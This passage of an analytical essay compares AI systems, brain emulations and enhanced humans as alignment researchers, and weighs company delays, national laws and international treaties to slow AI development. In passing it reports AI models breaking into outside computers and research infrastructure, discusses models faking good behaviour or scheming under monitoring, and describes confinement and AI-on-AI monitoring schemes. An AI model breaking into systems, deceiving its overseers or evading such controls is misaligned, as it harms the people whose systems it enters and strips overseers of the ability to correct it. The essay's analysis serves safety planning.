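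He also gives some evidence that AI motives are less strange than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. AI systems train on a vast amount of human writing, so they learn concepts like honesty early in training, and those concepts may shape the motives they develop. As of late 2025, when models misbehaved, they mostly did so for reasons people could understand, such as finishing a task. The same is true of the Claude models that broke into outside computers in 2026, though those break-ins also show that an AI can do serious harm without having alien goals.

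Carlsmith does not find this very reassuring for more powerful systems. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives to decline power, and wants to get out of that situation quickly if it arises. His argument applies much better to an AI researcher of roughly human ability than to a superintelligence.

### Do the motives survive?

Enhancement could change what people want as well as how well they think. Geneticists would choose variants for their effect on test scores, and the same variants might also affect temperament. If adults were enhanced in small steps, their friends and colleagues could compare them with their earlier selves after each one, which is a good reason to go slowly. This wouldn't be possible for someone enhanced as an embryo, because they would have no earlier self.

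Even a faithful emulation can change after it starts running. At fifty times human speed, it would live through fifty years in one calendar year. Most people's opinions and loyalties change a good deal over fifty years, and psychologists have no data on anyone who has lived as strangely as an emulation would. If a human colleague took an hour to answer a question, the emulation would wait two days for the reply, and most of its company might be copies of itself.

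*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes limiting drift in an emulation's motives by restarting it often. An operator saves the emulation in a state whose motives have been tested thoroughly, runs copies of that state for a limited time, then deletes them and starts fresh ones, so that no copy runs long enough to drift far. But at fifty times human speed, a copy limited to one week of its own time would last less than three and a half hours, and everything it had learned would be lost when it was deleted. Shulman suggests saving a new state after a copy has learned something useful. The operator would then have to test the new state and distinguish learning from drift. That distinction is especially hard to make in alignment research, because a good researcher should sometimes change her mind about what is dangerous.

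Deliberate changes may be a bigger threat than drift. Operators could alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery, try each change on many copies and keep the most productive. Shulman expects most such experiments to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. In a competitive market, operators might still adopt an alteration that raised output at some risk to sanity or values, because those who refused would lose business. The market would also favour emulations that accept deletion. A company could save a worker's state when she is most alert, start a copy from it for every short task and delete the copy afterwards, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold. After enough of this selection, the typical emulation might have quite unusual motives. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon therefore treats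 emulation as a possible help in building safe AI but "not a stable resting point".

Copying a person also copies their faults. Suppose that one respected researcher in ten would abuse great power (an invented figure). Among a thousand different researchers, about a hundred would abuse it and nine hundred could stop them. With a thousand copies of one researcher, there is a 10% chance that all of them would abuse it, leaving nobody to object. Making a hundred copies each of ten people is safer only if enough groups must agree before acting. If important actions need the agreement of at least six of the ten groups, the chance that six or more would abuse their power is about one in 6,800. If any group can act alone, the chance that at least one would do so is 65%. These figures assume that the ten people's faults are independent, which is optimistic if the same committee chose them all.

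The copies would also share her blind spots, just as copies of one AI do. Good motives would not prevent the kind of undetected errors that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns AI could make.

### Can people check an AI's motives better than a person's?

AI developers shape an AI's motives far more actively than parents and schools shape a person's, and Carlsmith thinks giving an AI good motives may be easier than creating an emulation that has them. Developers can also rerun an AI from the same point repeatedly, as Anthropic did after the break-ins. A biological human would remember the earlier tests and would probably resign if they continued.

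Much of this would be possible with an emulation. Shulman imagines exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. AI therefore has a much smaller trust advantage over emulated people than over ordinary people. Emulations would also share AI's biggest weakness as a test subject, since a clever emulated researcher might realise she was being tested and behave accordingly. Nobody can safely give her a convincing opportunity to take over the world either.

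*Giving AIs safe motivations* describes how developers might deal with this problem in AI. They would first make sure that the AI follows instructions where mistakes are harmless, and that it isn't faking good behaviour. They would then have to predict whether it will also follow instructions where mistakes are dangerous. Attempts to prevent the faking could easily fail, according to the essay.

However, people understand one another much better than they understand AI. We have thousands of years of experience with human greed, loyalty and self-deception, and a researcher's colleagues may have known her for decades. Developers' control over AI training is less useful if they can't tell what the training has produced, and Anthropic's automated tests missed severe misalignment that the company had deliberately put into a model. For work at about the level of a human expert, a person with a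 good record is therefore still the safer choice. Our experience with people becomes a less useful guide as a person is sped up, copied and given more power, because we have no experience with anyone like that.

AI could eventually become more trustworthy than people. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike hopes for a model as good as people at alignment research "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. This is sensible, since people are not a very high standard, but nobody yet has a test that would show when an AI has met that aim.

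### A thousand copies of one good researcher

If a laboratory emulated its most respected alignment researcher, ran a thousand copies of her at fifty times human speed and gave them control of its computers, her motives would be the same as before. But every night between six in the evening and nine the next morning, while the staff were at home, each copy would live through a month, and the copies together would live through about 85 years.

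The laboratory should first take away her control of the computers, because with it the copies could edit their own minds, make more of themselves or prevent anyone from pausing them. Someone else should decide when copies start and stop, and should keep the saved versions where no copy can reach them. The laboratory could also run her only in office hours, when people are there to watch. At 40 hours a week, her output would fall from 50,000 researcher-years a year to about 12,000. That is still about 19 times what the 620 people in technical AI safety can do, so the laboratory could accept the loss. Even at the reduced hours, nobody could read all her work.

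A project that emulates a researcher should also emulate several people who disagree with her, and require copies of different people to approve anything that would be hard to undo. To detect drift, it could show a long-running copy's decisions to a fresh copy from the researcher's original scan and ask whether she endorses them. No biological human can be checked this way. The check would not find mistakes she was already making when she was scanned.

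Other safeguards would have to protect everyone from the laboratory. Suppose its owner asks an emulated researcher to help with something illegal, and she would refuse 99 times out of 100. The owner could put the request to a thousand fresh copies of her in slightly different ways, and about ten would agree. He could then delete the rest and copy those ten. Her tendency to refuse protects people only if an outside body keeps a record of every copy and can stop the owner from doing this.

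A thousand fast copies of an AI would also need most of these precautions. Her human motives mainly give the laboratory a better reason to believe her research. Because it has known her for years, its reviewers can concentrate on finding honest mistakes. This is a large advantage in conceptual research, but it does not justify giving her control of the computers.

### Consent, ownership and deletion

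Some of these safeguards would be wrong to impose on a person without her consent. She might agree before her death to let others copy, test and pause her, and every copy would remember agreeing. But people can usually withdraw from an experiment or leave a job. If a copy wants to stop after a year, someone has to decide whether it may go on living, who will pay for that, and what it will do. A child enhanced as an embryo hasn't agreed to anything, and must be free to grow up and ignore alignment.

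Deletion is the hardest case because it is also Shulman's main protection against drift. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers thought that someone survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. A volunteer who believes she would survive might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. But accepting only such volunteers would exclude many good researchers, and a copy may feel differently when it is about to be deleted. A copy that fears deletion has an ordinary human reason to deceive its overseers or escape.

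Safety also depends on who owns the emulations. Anyone who steals an emulation's file gets a skilled workforce, and Shulman expects the incentive for piracy to be unprecedented. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that sharing emulation technology openly would be safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but might be more dangerous if they can't. They leaned towards openness, which looks harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into OpenAI's research infrastructure.

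The political risks are larger. Cheap emulations could push wages down to the cost of running a computer, which is far too little for a biological human to live on. A government could also copy one loyal official billions of times to staff its army and police, and replace each copy before its loyalty changed. Shulman notes that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or enforce a permanent dictatorship. Copying could also make war more likely, because a country of self-sacrificing copies might accept a nuclear exchange that destroyed 90% of them if it could replace them afterwards. Biological enhancement would create inequality more slowly, but a small group of enhanced people would still make decisions for everyone that others might not be able to understand.

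The harm could begin with the first emulated animals. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers their moral status uncertain and proposes judging how people treat them by analogy with real animals. Saad (2025) wants people to consider the ethics of developing emulations well before they arrive, even though their arrival may be decades away.

AI labour raises many of the same questions, as Carlsmith acknowledges, but the status of AI systems is much less clear. Hardly anyone doubts that an enhanced human has rights, and a faithful emulation of a person would have a strong claim to them. Developers routinely reset, retrain and delete AI models. If they had to treat emulations as people, they would lose many of the methods that make a fast, copyable worker safe to use. Otherwise, they would risk doing terrible harm to people they had chosen for their good character.

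The table compares the four kinds of worker, assuming for emulations that the copying is faithful.

| Worker | Motives | How well others can check them | Diversity of error | Power if they go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary humans | Familiar, and usually decent within society's limits | Long personal records, but few repeatable tests | High, though they share training and funders | Small for most individuals |
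| Biologically enhanced humans | Probably still human, but unproven at new levels of ability | Good for adults with a record; embryos must first grow up | Fairly high, but lower if there are only a few of them | Greater, but each has one body and thinks at human speed |
| Emulations | Human at first, but may drift or be altered | Repeatable tests, at a high ethical cost | Very low among copies of one person; higher if many people are copied | Very great, because they are fast and easy to copy |
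| AI | Shaped by training and poorly understood | Repeatable tests and access to internals, but it may recognise a test or fake good behaviour | Low among copies of one model; higher across developers | Very great, for the same reasons |

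## How much time can restraint buy, and at what cost?

Most methods of enhancing or emulating people would take decades, and AI developers will not wait that long unless they are forced to. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait at least six weeks before starting to train its next model. A longer pause would require a national law or an international agreement, and would be harder to enforce and cost more.

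### One company's delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next frontier model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety work.

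The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate is only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small because Anthropic is holding back one training run while its other research continues.

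Moving a hundred people to safety work may matter more than the six weeks. That is about a sixth of the number who worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. If they stay in safety work, Anthropic will have done more to extend the safety range than to slow frontier development.

Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, so that AI can't improve AI too fast for people to keep control. Lifland projects that such a law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it applied throughout, would delay the first by about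 two weeks and the second by about four.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait after every new model would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. If the ratio of delay to wait stayed the same as in the 60-day estimate, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months after every new model.

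### Burning a lead

A company that stops altogether gains more time, but it falls behind once its lead has gone. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). One American company might therefore be able to stop for three months before losing its lead, while all of them acting together might have six to twelve. A lead can also disappear suddenly if somebody steals the model, so it makes sense to spend part of the time on security.

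A company that has used up its lead has to resume development or drop out of the race. One commenter on the same post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that if a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's, it makes the world less safe by stopping. But every company can claim to be safer than its rivals, and these claims can't all be true.

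The companies could avoid this problem by slowing down together. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call to do so, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, whom Amodei compares to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because a government can punish the bank. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf's criticism of voluntary promises is fair, though Amodei is also asking for laws.

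### National law

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about national regulation. A company would submit a safety case before each dangerous step, and a regulator outside the race would decide whether to allow it. Companies could still compete and keep secrets from one another. The US Federal Aviation Administration already certifies aircraft without building any. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to hold a company that might kill everyone to standards at least as strict as those governments set for airlines and nuclear plants.

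*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious bills of this kind were pending in the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

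The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of development. It would let CAISI, a federal AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other resources go into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Only one Republican backs the draft so far.

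A serious problem with the draft is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the draft in December 2026, the delayed measures would not apply until June 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that AI will probably be able to replace all human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. If they are right, developers would reach that point before most measures other than the emergency orders took effect.

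Governments can move faster than this when they want to. Parekh writes that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But taking a model off the market doesn't stop its developer from using it to build the next one.

The United States would lose its lead over China after six to twelve months of a purely national pause. Tighter chip controls could extend that period, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names three chip bills that Amodei supports for this purpose. Lifland argues that this is still far too little time. He and his colleagues think people need many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI speeding up the research, and that such a long slowdown probably requires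 an agreement with China.

### An international agreement

Such an agreement would probably begin with computing power, because governments can find and count the hardware. A few companies, notably ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, dominate the supply of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Large data centres are also hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could visit them, and chips could report their location and activity. If a country threw the inspectors out, others could threaten to attack its data centres. Carlsmith suggests building approved data centres in places where such an attack would be easy, so that each side would have more reason to trust the other. However, an attack could start a war between great powers.

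In 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed a treaty, led by the United States and China, solely to halt progress towards superintelligence. It would limit the size of training runs, track chips to enforce the limits, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The AI Futures Project counts the treaty among the deals worth negotiating. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to reach a deal. He would have it resume, slowly, only if China is determined to race regardless.

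Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His plan still includes talks with China, and the White House has taken steps towards a US-Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline would fall far short of a treaty.

Carlsmith shows that when a race to build superintelligence could itself be fatal, a country may do better by waiting if its rival also waits, contrary to the common assumption that racing is always better. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. We can give a surviving world an invented value of 100 if your country leads it, 40 if the rival does and 70 if they share it. If the rival races, winning has an expected value of 50 and losing has one of 16, so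 your country should race too. If the rival waits, racing still has an expected value of 50, but waiting has one of 63. Each country should therefore wait as long as it expects the other to wait.

This works only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 5% values racing at 95 and will race whatever its rival does. Evidence that convinces governments of the risk may therefore help a treaty as much as better inspection would.

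Carlsmith's preferred system of checkpoints is harder to run between rivals than a simple halt. Judging whether a new American model is safe could require inspectors to study its design, and some of them might secretly work for China. Any secrets they passed on could speed up a hidden Chinese project and shorten the pause. Under MIRI's treaty, nobody would seek approval for a new model, so inspectors would not need to learn its design. But the treaty gives little help in deciding when development may resume.

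### Why better algorithms limit a pause

Controlling chips is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Carlsmith cites Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Suppose the leading developer pauses while a hidden project with a fraction *c* of its computing power carries on. If the halving time is *h*, the project catches up after

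*t = h × log₂(1 ÷ c)*

With 10% of the leader's computing power, the project has to become ten times as efficient, which takes 3.3 halvings, or about 2.2 years. With 1%, it takes 6.6 halvings, or about 4.4 years. Ho and colleagues were 95% confident that the halving time lay between 5 and 14 months, so the range of possible answers is wide.

| Halving time | Catch-up with 10% of the computing power | Catch-up with 1% |
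|---|---|---|
| 4 months (twice the historical pace) | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 14 months | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 24 months (a third of the historical pace) | 6.6 | 13.3 |

The eight-month figure describes a period before AI did much of the research. If METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, mostly because of AI, the halving time there may now be four months or less. A hidden project could get the same speedup if it had a copy of a frontier model and enough chips to run it.

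The project would move more slowly because it would have fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments, would have to work in secret, and could no longer learn from papers that the leading companies would otherwise have published. In the formula Greenblatt uses, a project with as much labour as the leader but a tenth of the computing power for experiments progresses at about 35% of the leader's pace. If the leader's halving time is eight months, the project's is about 23 months, and it needs more than six years to catch up. The formula may not hold for such a large gap, but it suggests that 2.2 years is too pessimistic if a treaty removes most chips from circulation before the pause begins.

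An agreement could also compensate for better algorithms by lowering its limits on computing power over time. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the limit would have to halve every eight months too. A limit of 100,000 chips would fall to about 1,600 after four years. Clusters that small are much easier to hide than large data centres, and many more companies and countries could afford one.

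Banning the research itself is far more difficult. A government can probably deter most of it at home, as governments already do with research on chemical and biological weapons, but checking on a rival is harder. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned it but had no effective means of inspection. Research on algorithms needs less equipment than that programme did, so it may be easier to hide.

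Carlsmith has doubts about a pause of several decades, but he concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI from being built for at least a few years, and potentially for quite a bit longer. He thinks political will can change, since the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War once they understood the threat. But even a determined coalition would have to detect research that needs little more than clever people and a modest number of chips.

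### The people who would die waiting

A safe superintelligence might cure most diseases and greatly extend people's lives, so people it could have saved would die during each year of delay. Bostrom (2026), whose argument Carlsmith discusses, considers only the interests of people alive today. He concludes that even a perfectly run pause should usually be short. Once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, he would accept a delay of a few years at most. This holds even if superintelligence would at first be 99% likely to kill everyone, because the best length of pause depends on how fast further research reduces the risk.

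A simple model shows how the argument works. Let *r* be the risk of disaster if developers launch superintelligence now, *d* the amount by which another year of research would reduce it, and *m* the chance of dying from something else during that year. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − *r*, while waiting a year succeeds with probability (1 − *m*) × (1 − *r* + *d*). Waiting is therefore better when

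*d > m × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − m)*

Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5% a year, assuming that people have an average of 40 years left to live. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. He also considers other threats to humanity as a whole, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and assumes a 10% risk from these over a century, or 0.1% a year. He estimates that even if superintelligence removed all these dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

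The table shows how long a pause is worth continuing if the risk starts at 30% and each year of research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The 30% and the shares are invented.

| Yearly background risk | Research removes 5% of the remaining risk a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom) | No pause | 5 years | 3 years |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith, individual deaths) | 17 years | 10 | 5 |
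| 0.1% (Carlsmith, other existential risks) | 54 years | 19 | 8 |

Bostrom's and Carlsmith's figures imply pauses of very different lengths, but both would accept a pause of several years if alignment research went well. Better researchers shorten the ideal pause because they reach diminishing returns sooner. If the research is very slow, a pause of any length may not be worth the harm to people alive today.

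Carlsmith's 0.75% is the better figure for a pause of a few years, since it is the current death rate. It is too low for a pause of several decades, because today's population is fairly young and will die at a higher rate as it ages. He also calls leaving out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and much less from a delay, a glaring moral omission. For anyone who gives future generations' interests much weight, the bottom row of the table is the main one to consider.

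The background risk may also change during the pause. Less dangerous AI could lower it by helping doctors and scientists. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI, and that "almost everyone" would still live to benefit from a safe superintelligence if we waited for one. That is true of a short wait, but at today's death rate about 600 million people would die during a ten-year pause. Carlsmith expects that giving up more capable AI would mean losing more than advocates of these tools hope. The risk could also rise, for instance if existing AI helped more people make biological weapons. Carlsmith mentions this as a reason to pause early, if at all, before such AI is widely available.

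### Power and rivals

Carlsmith's greatest concern about restraint is that it could put too much power in too few hands. A national regulator can approve or block a model without controlling any AI itself. No neutral body has that role between countries, so an international regime might merge all frontier development into one project, or rely on one country strong enough to force the rest to comply. In 2024, Amodei described a coalition of democracies that would deny its adversaries chips, use AI to gain military superiority, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that joined. Such a coalition could enforce a pause, but nobody would be able to stop it from abusing its position.

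Enforcing a ban on algorithmic research would make this worse, because it would require close surveillance of researchers and computers worldwide. Several bodies could at least share oversight of a unified project, and its powers could expire on a fixed date unless governments renewed them. Unrestrained development may also concentrate power in the company or country that wins the race, and a pause would give societies time to build better safeguards. Carlsmith does not claim to know which effect is larger.

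Restraint could also give an authoritarian government the lead, either because democracies regulate only themselves or because a joint pause gives their rivals time to catch up. Some advocates of a pause dismiss this risk because a misaligned superintelligence would kill people on both sides. But if alignment turns out fairly easy, whoever builds superintelligence first might rule permanently, so this risk, like the other downsides of delay, deserves more weight the safer AI looks.

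The end of a pause could also be dangerous. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, a developer's old chips could do the work of 64 times as many after four years, and the developer could jump several generations ahead as soon as the limits were lifted. Carlsmith's checkpoints would reduce this danger by relaxing the limits one step at a time, but developers have to be able to meet the standard for each step. A regime that demanded formal proof of safety might never approve anything, and the harms of delay would continue until a hidden project overtook the regulated developers.

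## Which labour suits which amount of restraint?

How long a pause has to last depends on who does the research. Suppose that today's researchers would need 20 years to work out how to build superintelligence safely, even as more people join them. A new source of labour arrives after *d* years and from then on makes the research *s* times as fast. Ordinary researchers carry on until it arrives, so the whole job takes

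*time = d + (20 − d) ÷ s*

| Who does the research | Arrives after | Speed-up | Whole job takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researchers | Already here | 1 | 20 years |
| AI that speeds up 80% of the work | 1 year | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| AI that speeds up 95% of the work | 1 year | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| Emulations | 10 years | 14.5 | 10.7 |
| Enhanced adults | 10 years | 3 | 13.3 |
| People selected as embryos | 25 years | 3 | 20, because they arrive too late to help |

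The AI speed-ups follow from Amdahl's law if AI works 50 times as fast as people. The other numbers are invented, and ten years is generous to both emulation and adult enhancement.

Nearly all of the emulations' 10.7 years is spent developing the technology, so doubling their speed-up would save only about four months, while having them a year earlier would save eleven months. For AI, the share of the work it can do matters more than when it arrives. Raising that share from 80% to 95% saves nearly three years, while having the slower AI six months earlier saves less than five months.

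People selected as embryos would start work five years after ordinary researchers had finished, so they matter only if the problem is much harder. If ordinary researchers needed 100 years, people selected as embryos could reduce that to 50, and enhanced adults to 40.

If ordinary researchers could never solve the alignment problem, emulations of them that were faster but no cleverer might not solve it either. An AI that only matches human experts might get stuck at the same point. Solving the problem would then require cleverer people, or emulations that could safely make themselves cleverer. Carlsmith mentions a version of the enhanced-human path in which emulations do this and nobody returns to aligning ordinary AI. That version would probably need a very long pause.

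### When is a more trusted source worth the wait?

Speed is no use if the research is wrong. Let *q* be the chance that a source's work is sound, *c* the chance in any year that restraint collapses, and *T* the time the whole job takes. If unsound work and an early collapse both end in disaster,

*chance of success = q × (1 − c)^T*

Both assumptions are harsh, since people may catch an error in time, and a collapse may come when most of the work is done.

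Emulations would finish 8.4 years later than the faster AI. If restraint has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 35% chance of collapsing during those extra years. If the emulations' work is 90% likely to be sound, waiting for them is then better only if the AI's work is less than 59% likely to be sound. With a 1% yearly chance of collapse, that threshold rises to 83%.

But people could spend part of the pause testing the AI before relying on it. Suppose the AI's work is 50% likely to be sound at first, and each year of tests removes a fifth of the remaining doubt. People stop testing when the added risk of collapse from another year would outweigh the added confidence. In a less hopeful version, some errors escape every test, so confidence can approach 80% but never exceed it. The table gives the chance of success in both versions, assuming the faster AI is used and each of the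 three human sources is 90% likely to do sound work.

| Source of labour | 1% yearly chance of collapse | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, used at once | 49% | 44% | 39% |
| AI, tests can remove all doubt | 84% (after 11 years of tests) | 58% (4 years) | 43% (2 years) |
| AI, tests can't go beyond 80% | 68% (10 years) | 49% (3 years) | 40% (1 year) |
| Emulations | 81% | 52% | 29% |
| Enhanced adults | 79% | 45% | 22% |
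| Ordinary researchers | 74% | 32% | 11% |

If restraint is fragile, AI is the best choice in every version, and there is time for only a year or two of tests. If restraint is secure, the best choice depends on whether tests can remove all doubt. If they can, AI does slightly better than emulations, but if they can't, even ordinary researchers do better than AI.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis's group about how far such tests can go. The disagreement matters a great deal to governments that could hold AI back for 20 years, but little to a company with six months to spare, which has no other labour to turn to.

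### What is possible at each level?

The timing formula can also give the amount of research done by a given date. Suppose developers would take the dangerous step in two years if nobody restrained them. The table shows how much research each source of labour could complete by then, or by the end of a pause, in years of work at the ordinary pace. A source with a figure of 20 or more could finish the research in time.

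| Level of restraint | Ordinary researchers | AI, speed-up 4.6 | AI, speed-up 14.5 | Enhanced adults | Emulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Nine extra months | 3 | 9 | 26 | 3 | 3 |
| Four extra years | 6 | 24 | 74 | 6 | 6 |
| Fifteen extra years | 17 | 75 | 233 | 31 | 112 |

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) similarly sorts safety plans by how much political will there is and how much time it provides. The plans range from A, with strong international cooperation, to E, with almost no effort.

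**With no restraint**, only AI can add much labour, and even the faster AI falls short in this example. Greenblatt's Plan D is for a company that gives safety little support. A small team inside it gets whatever research it can out of AI with limited computing power, and prepares for a hand-off that might be safe. Under Plan E there is hardly a team, so the priority is to create political will. Without restraint, human researchers don't have time to do most of the research themselves, so they probably do the most good by building the tests and monitoring that make AI's work usable.

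Greenblatt's Plan C gives a leading company two to nine months for safety work. AI is still the only source of labour fast enough to use in that time, and the company has to choose carefully when to pause. Nine months with the slower AI produces about three and a half years' worth of ordinary research, compared with nearly eleven years' worth with the faster one. This is a reason to pause late, but a more capable AI is also more dangerous if it is scheming.

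A sensible place to stop is the first AI that could do all of the alignment research if people could trust it. Beyond that point, more capability adds danger and may not speed up the work if people still have to check it. The company shouldn't use up its whole lead before relying on the AI, because the AI will need time to make its successors safe.

**A few years.** Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In this example, four years are enough for even the slower AI to finish. With that much time, developers could keep people involved throughout, test the AI for longer, and repeat studies with doubtful results. Emulations and enhanced adults still arrive too late, unless AI greatly speeds up their development.

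When restraint lasts about ten years or more, as it does under Plan A, the slower sources of labour become serious options and trust starts to matter more than speed. A pause of just over ten years would still suit emulation poorly, because a delay of two or three years in developing the technology would use up most of the time left for research. Methods that start with embryos need at least 25 years, plus time for the research.

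**Permanent.** Carlsmith thinks that giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake, and that restraint will be too imperfect in practice to achieve it. People could still stop AI development without deciding what comes next, and use the time to improve how societies reason and make decisions. But if restraint may fail one day, somebody should continue alignment research.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI taking over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The plans with more time also involve far more money, effort and cooperation, so the difference doesn't measure the value of time alone. Despite Plan A's lower risk, he concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This makes sense if he expects little political will, because improving a likely plan can save more lives than improving a much safer one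 that governments will probably never adopt.

### AI 2040

The most detailed plan for a long delay also relies on AI labour. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

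Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, goes through the steps:

1. In the late 2020s, the United States and China agree to control the supply of new AI chips together. They track down existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
2. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a common limit on AI capability at the same rate. Existing companies still train and sell the models.
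3. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts, and run up to billions of copies. Many of these work on alignment.
4. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Human governments still make ordinary policy. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander would let the AIs take until 2100 if they needed to.

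Until the AIs have earned trust, safety depends on keeping them confined. They run in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people, while other teams keep trying to break the security. The AIs' first job is to help make themselves trustworthy enough for the rest of the research. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops at human-level AI.

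This option uses models that might be scheming, under close monitoring and control. Carlsmith finds that frightening, but developers here would have much more time than he assumed. Because they don't have to rush, they can keep the models' written reasoning readable and wait for a second country's inspectors to repeat a test.

There would still be too much research for people to check. Alexander speaks of tens of billions of researcher-years, while the human field, at its present rate of growth, would supply about 5,000 in five years. Even ten billion researcher-years of AI work would be two million times as much, so AI would have to do almost all the checking. Using AIs from several companies would reduce shared mistakes, though they all learn from much the same human writing. Alexander's best hope is that the research leads to a new kind of AI whose safety people can prove mathematically.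 People could then check the proof and ignore most of the work that led to it, but they would still have to judge whether the proof covered what they cared about.

The plan could have used the same years to enhance people, but Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to wait much longer than a decade or two. International agreements break down. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its own chips might build dangerous AI after somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually a university could afford the equipment to train a dangerous model. A longer wait also increases the total risk from pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that AI might have prevented. These are strong reasons against relying on methods that start with embryos,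 but weaker ones against emulation, which might be ready within the same decade or two if AI helped.

### What does each source need a pause to permit?

A pause on AI development can stop the alignment research it was meant to allow. Carlsmith points out that a regime relying on AIs to do this research has to permit models capable enough for the job and let them use enough computing power. Both are hard to allow, because a country that runs a million AIs on alignment research could order them to work on capabilities the next day, and its rivals would have little time to react.

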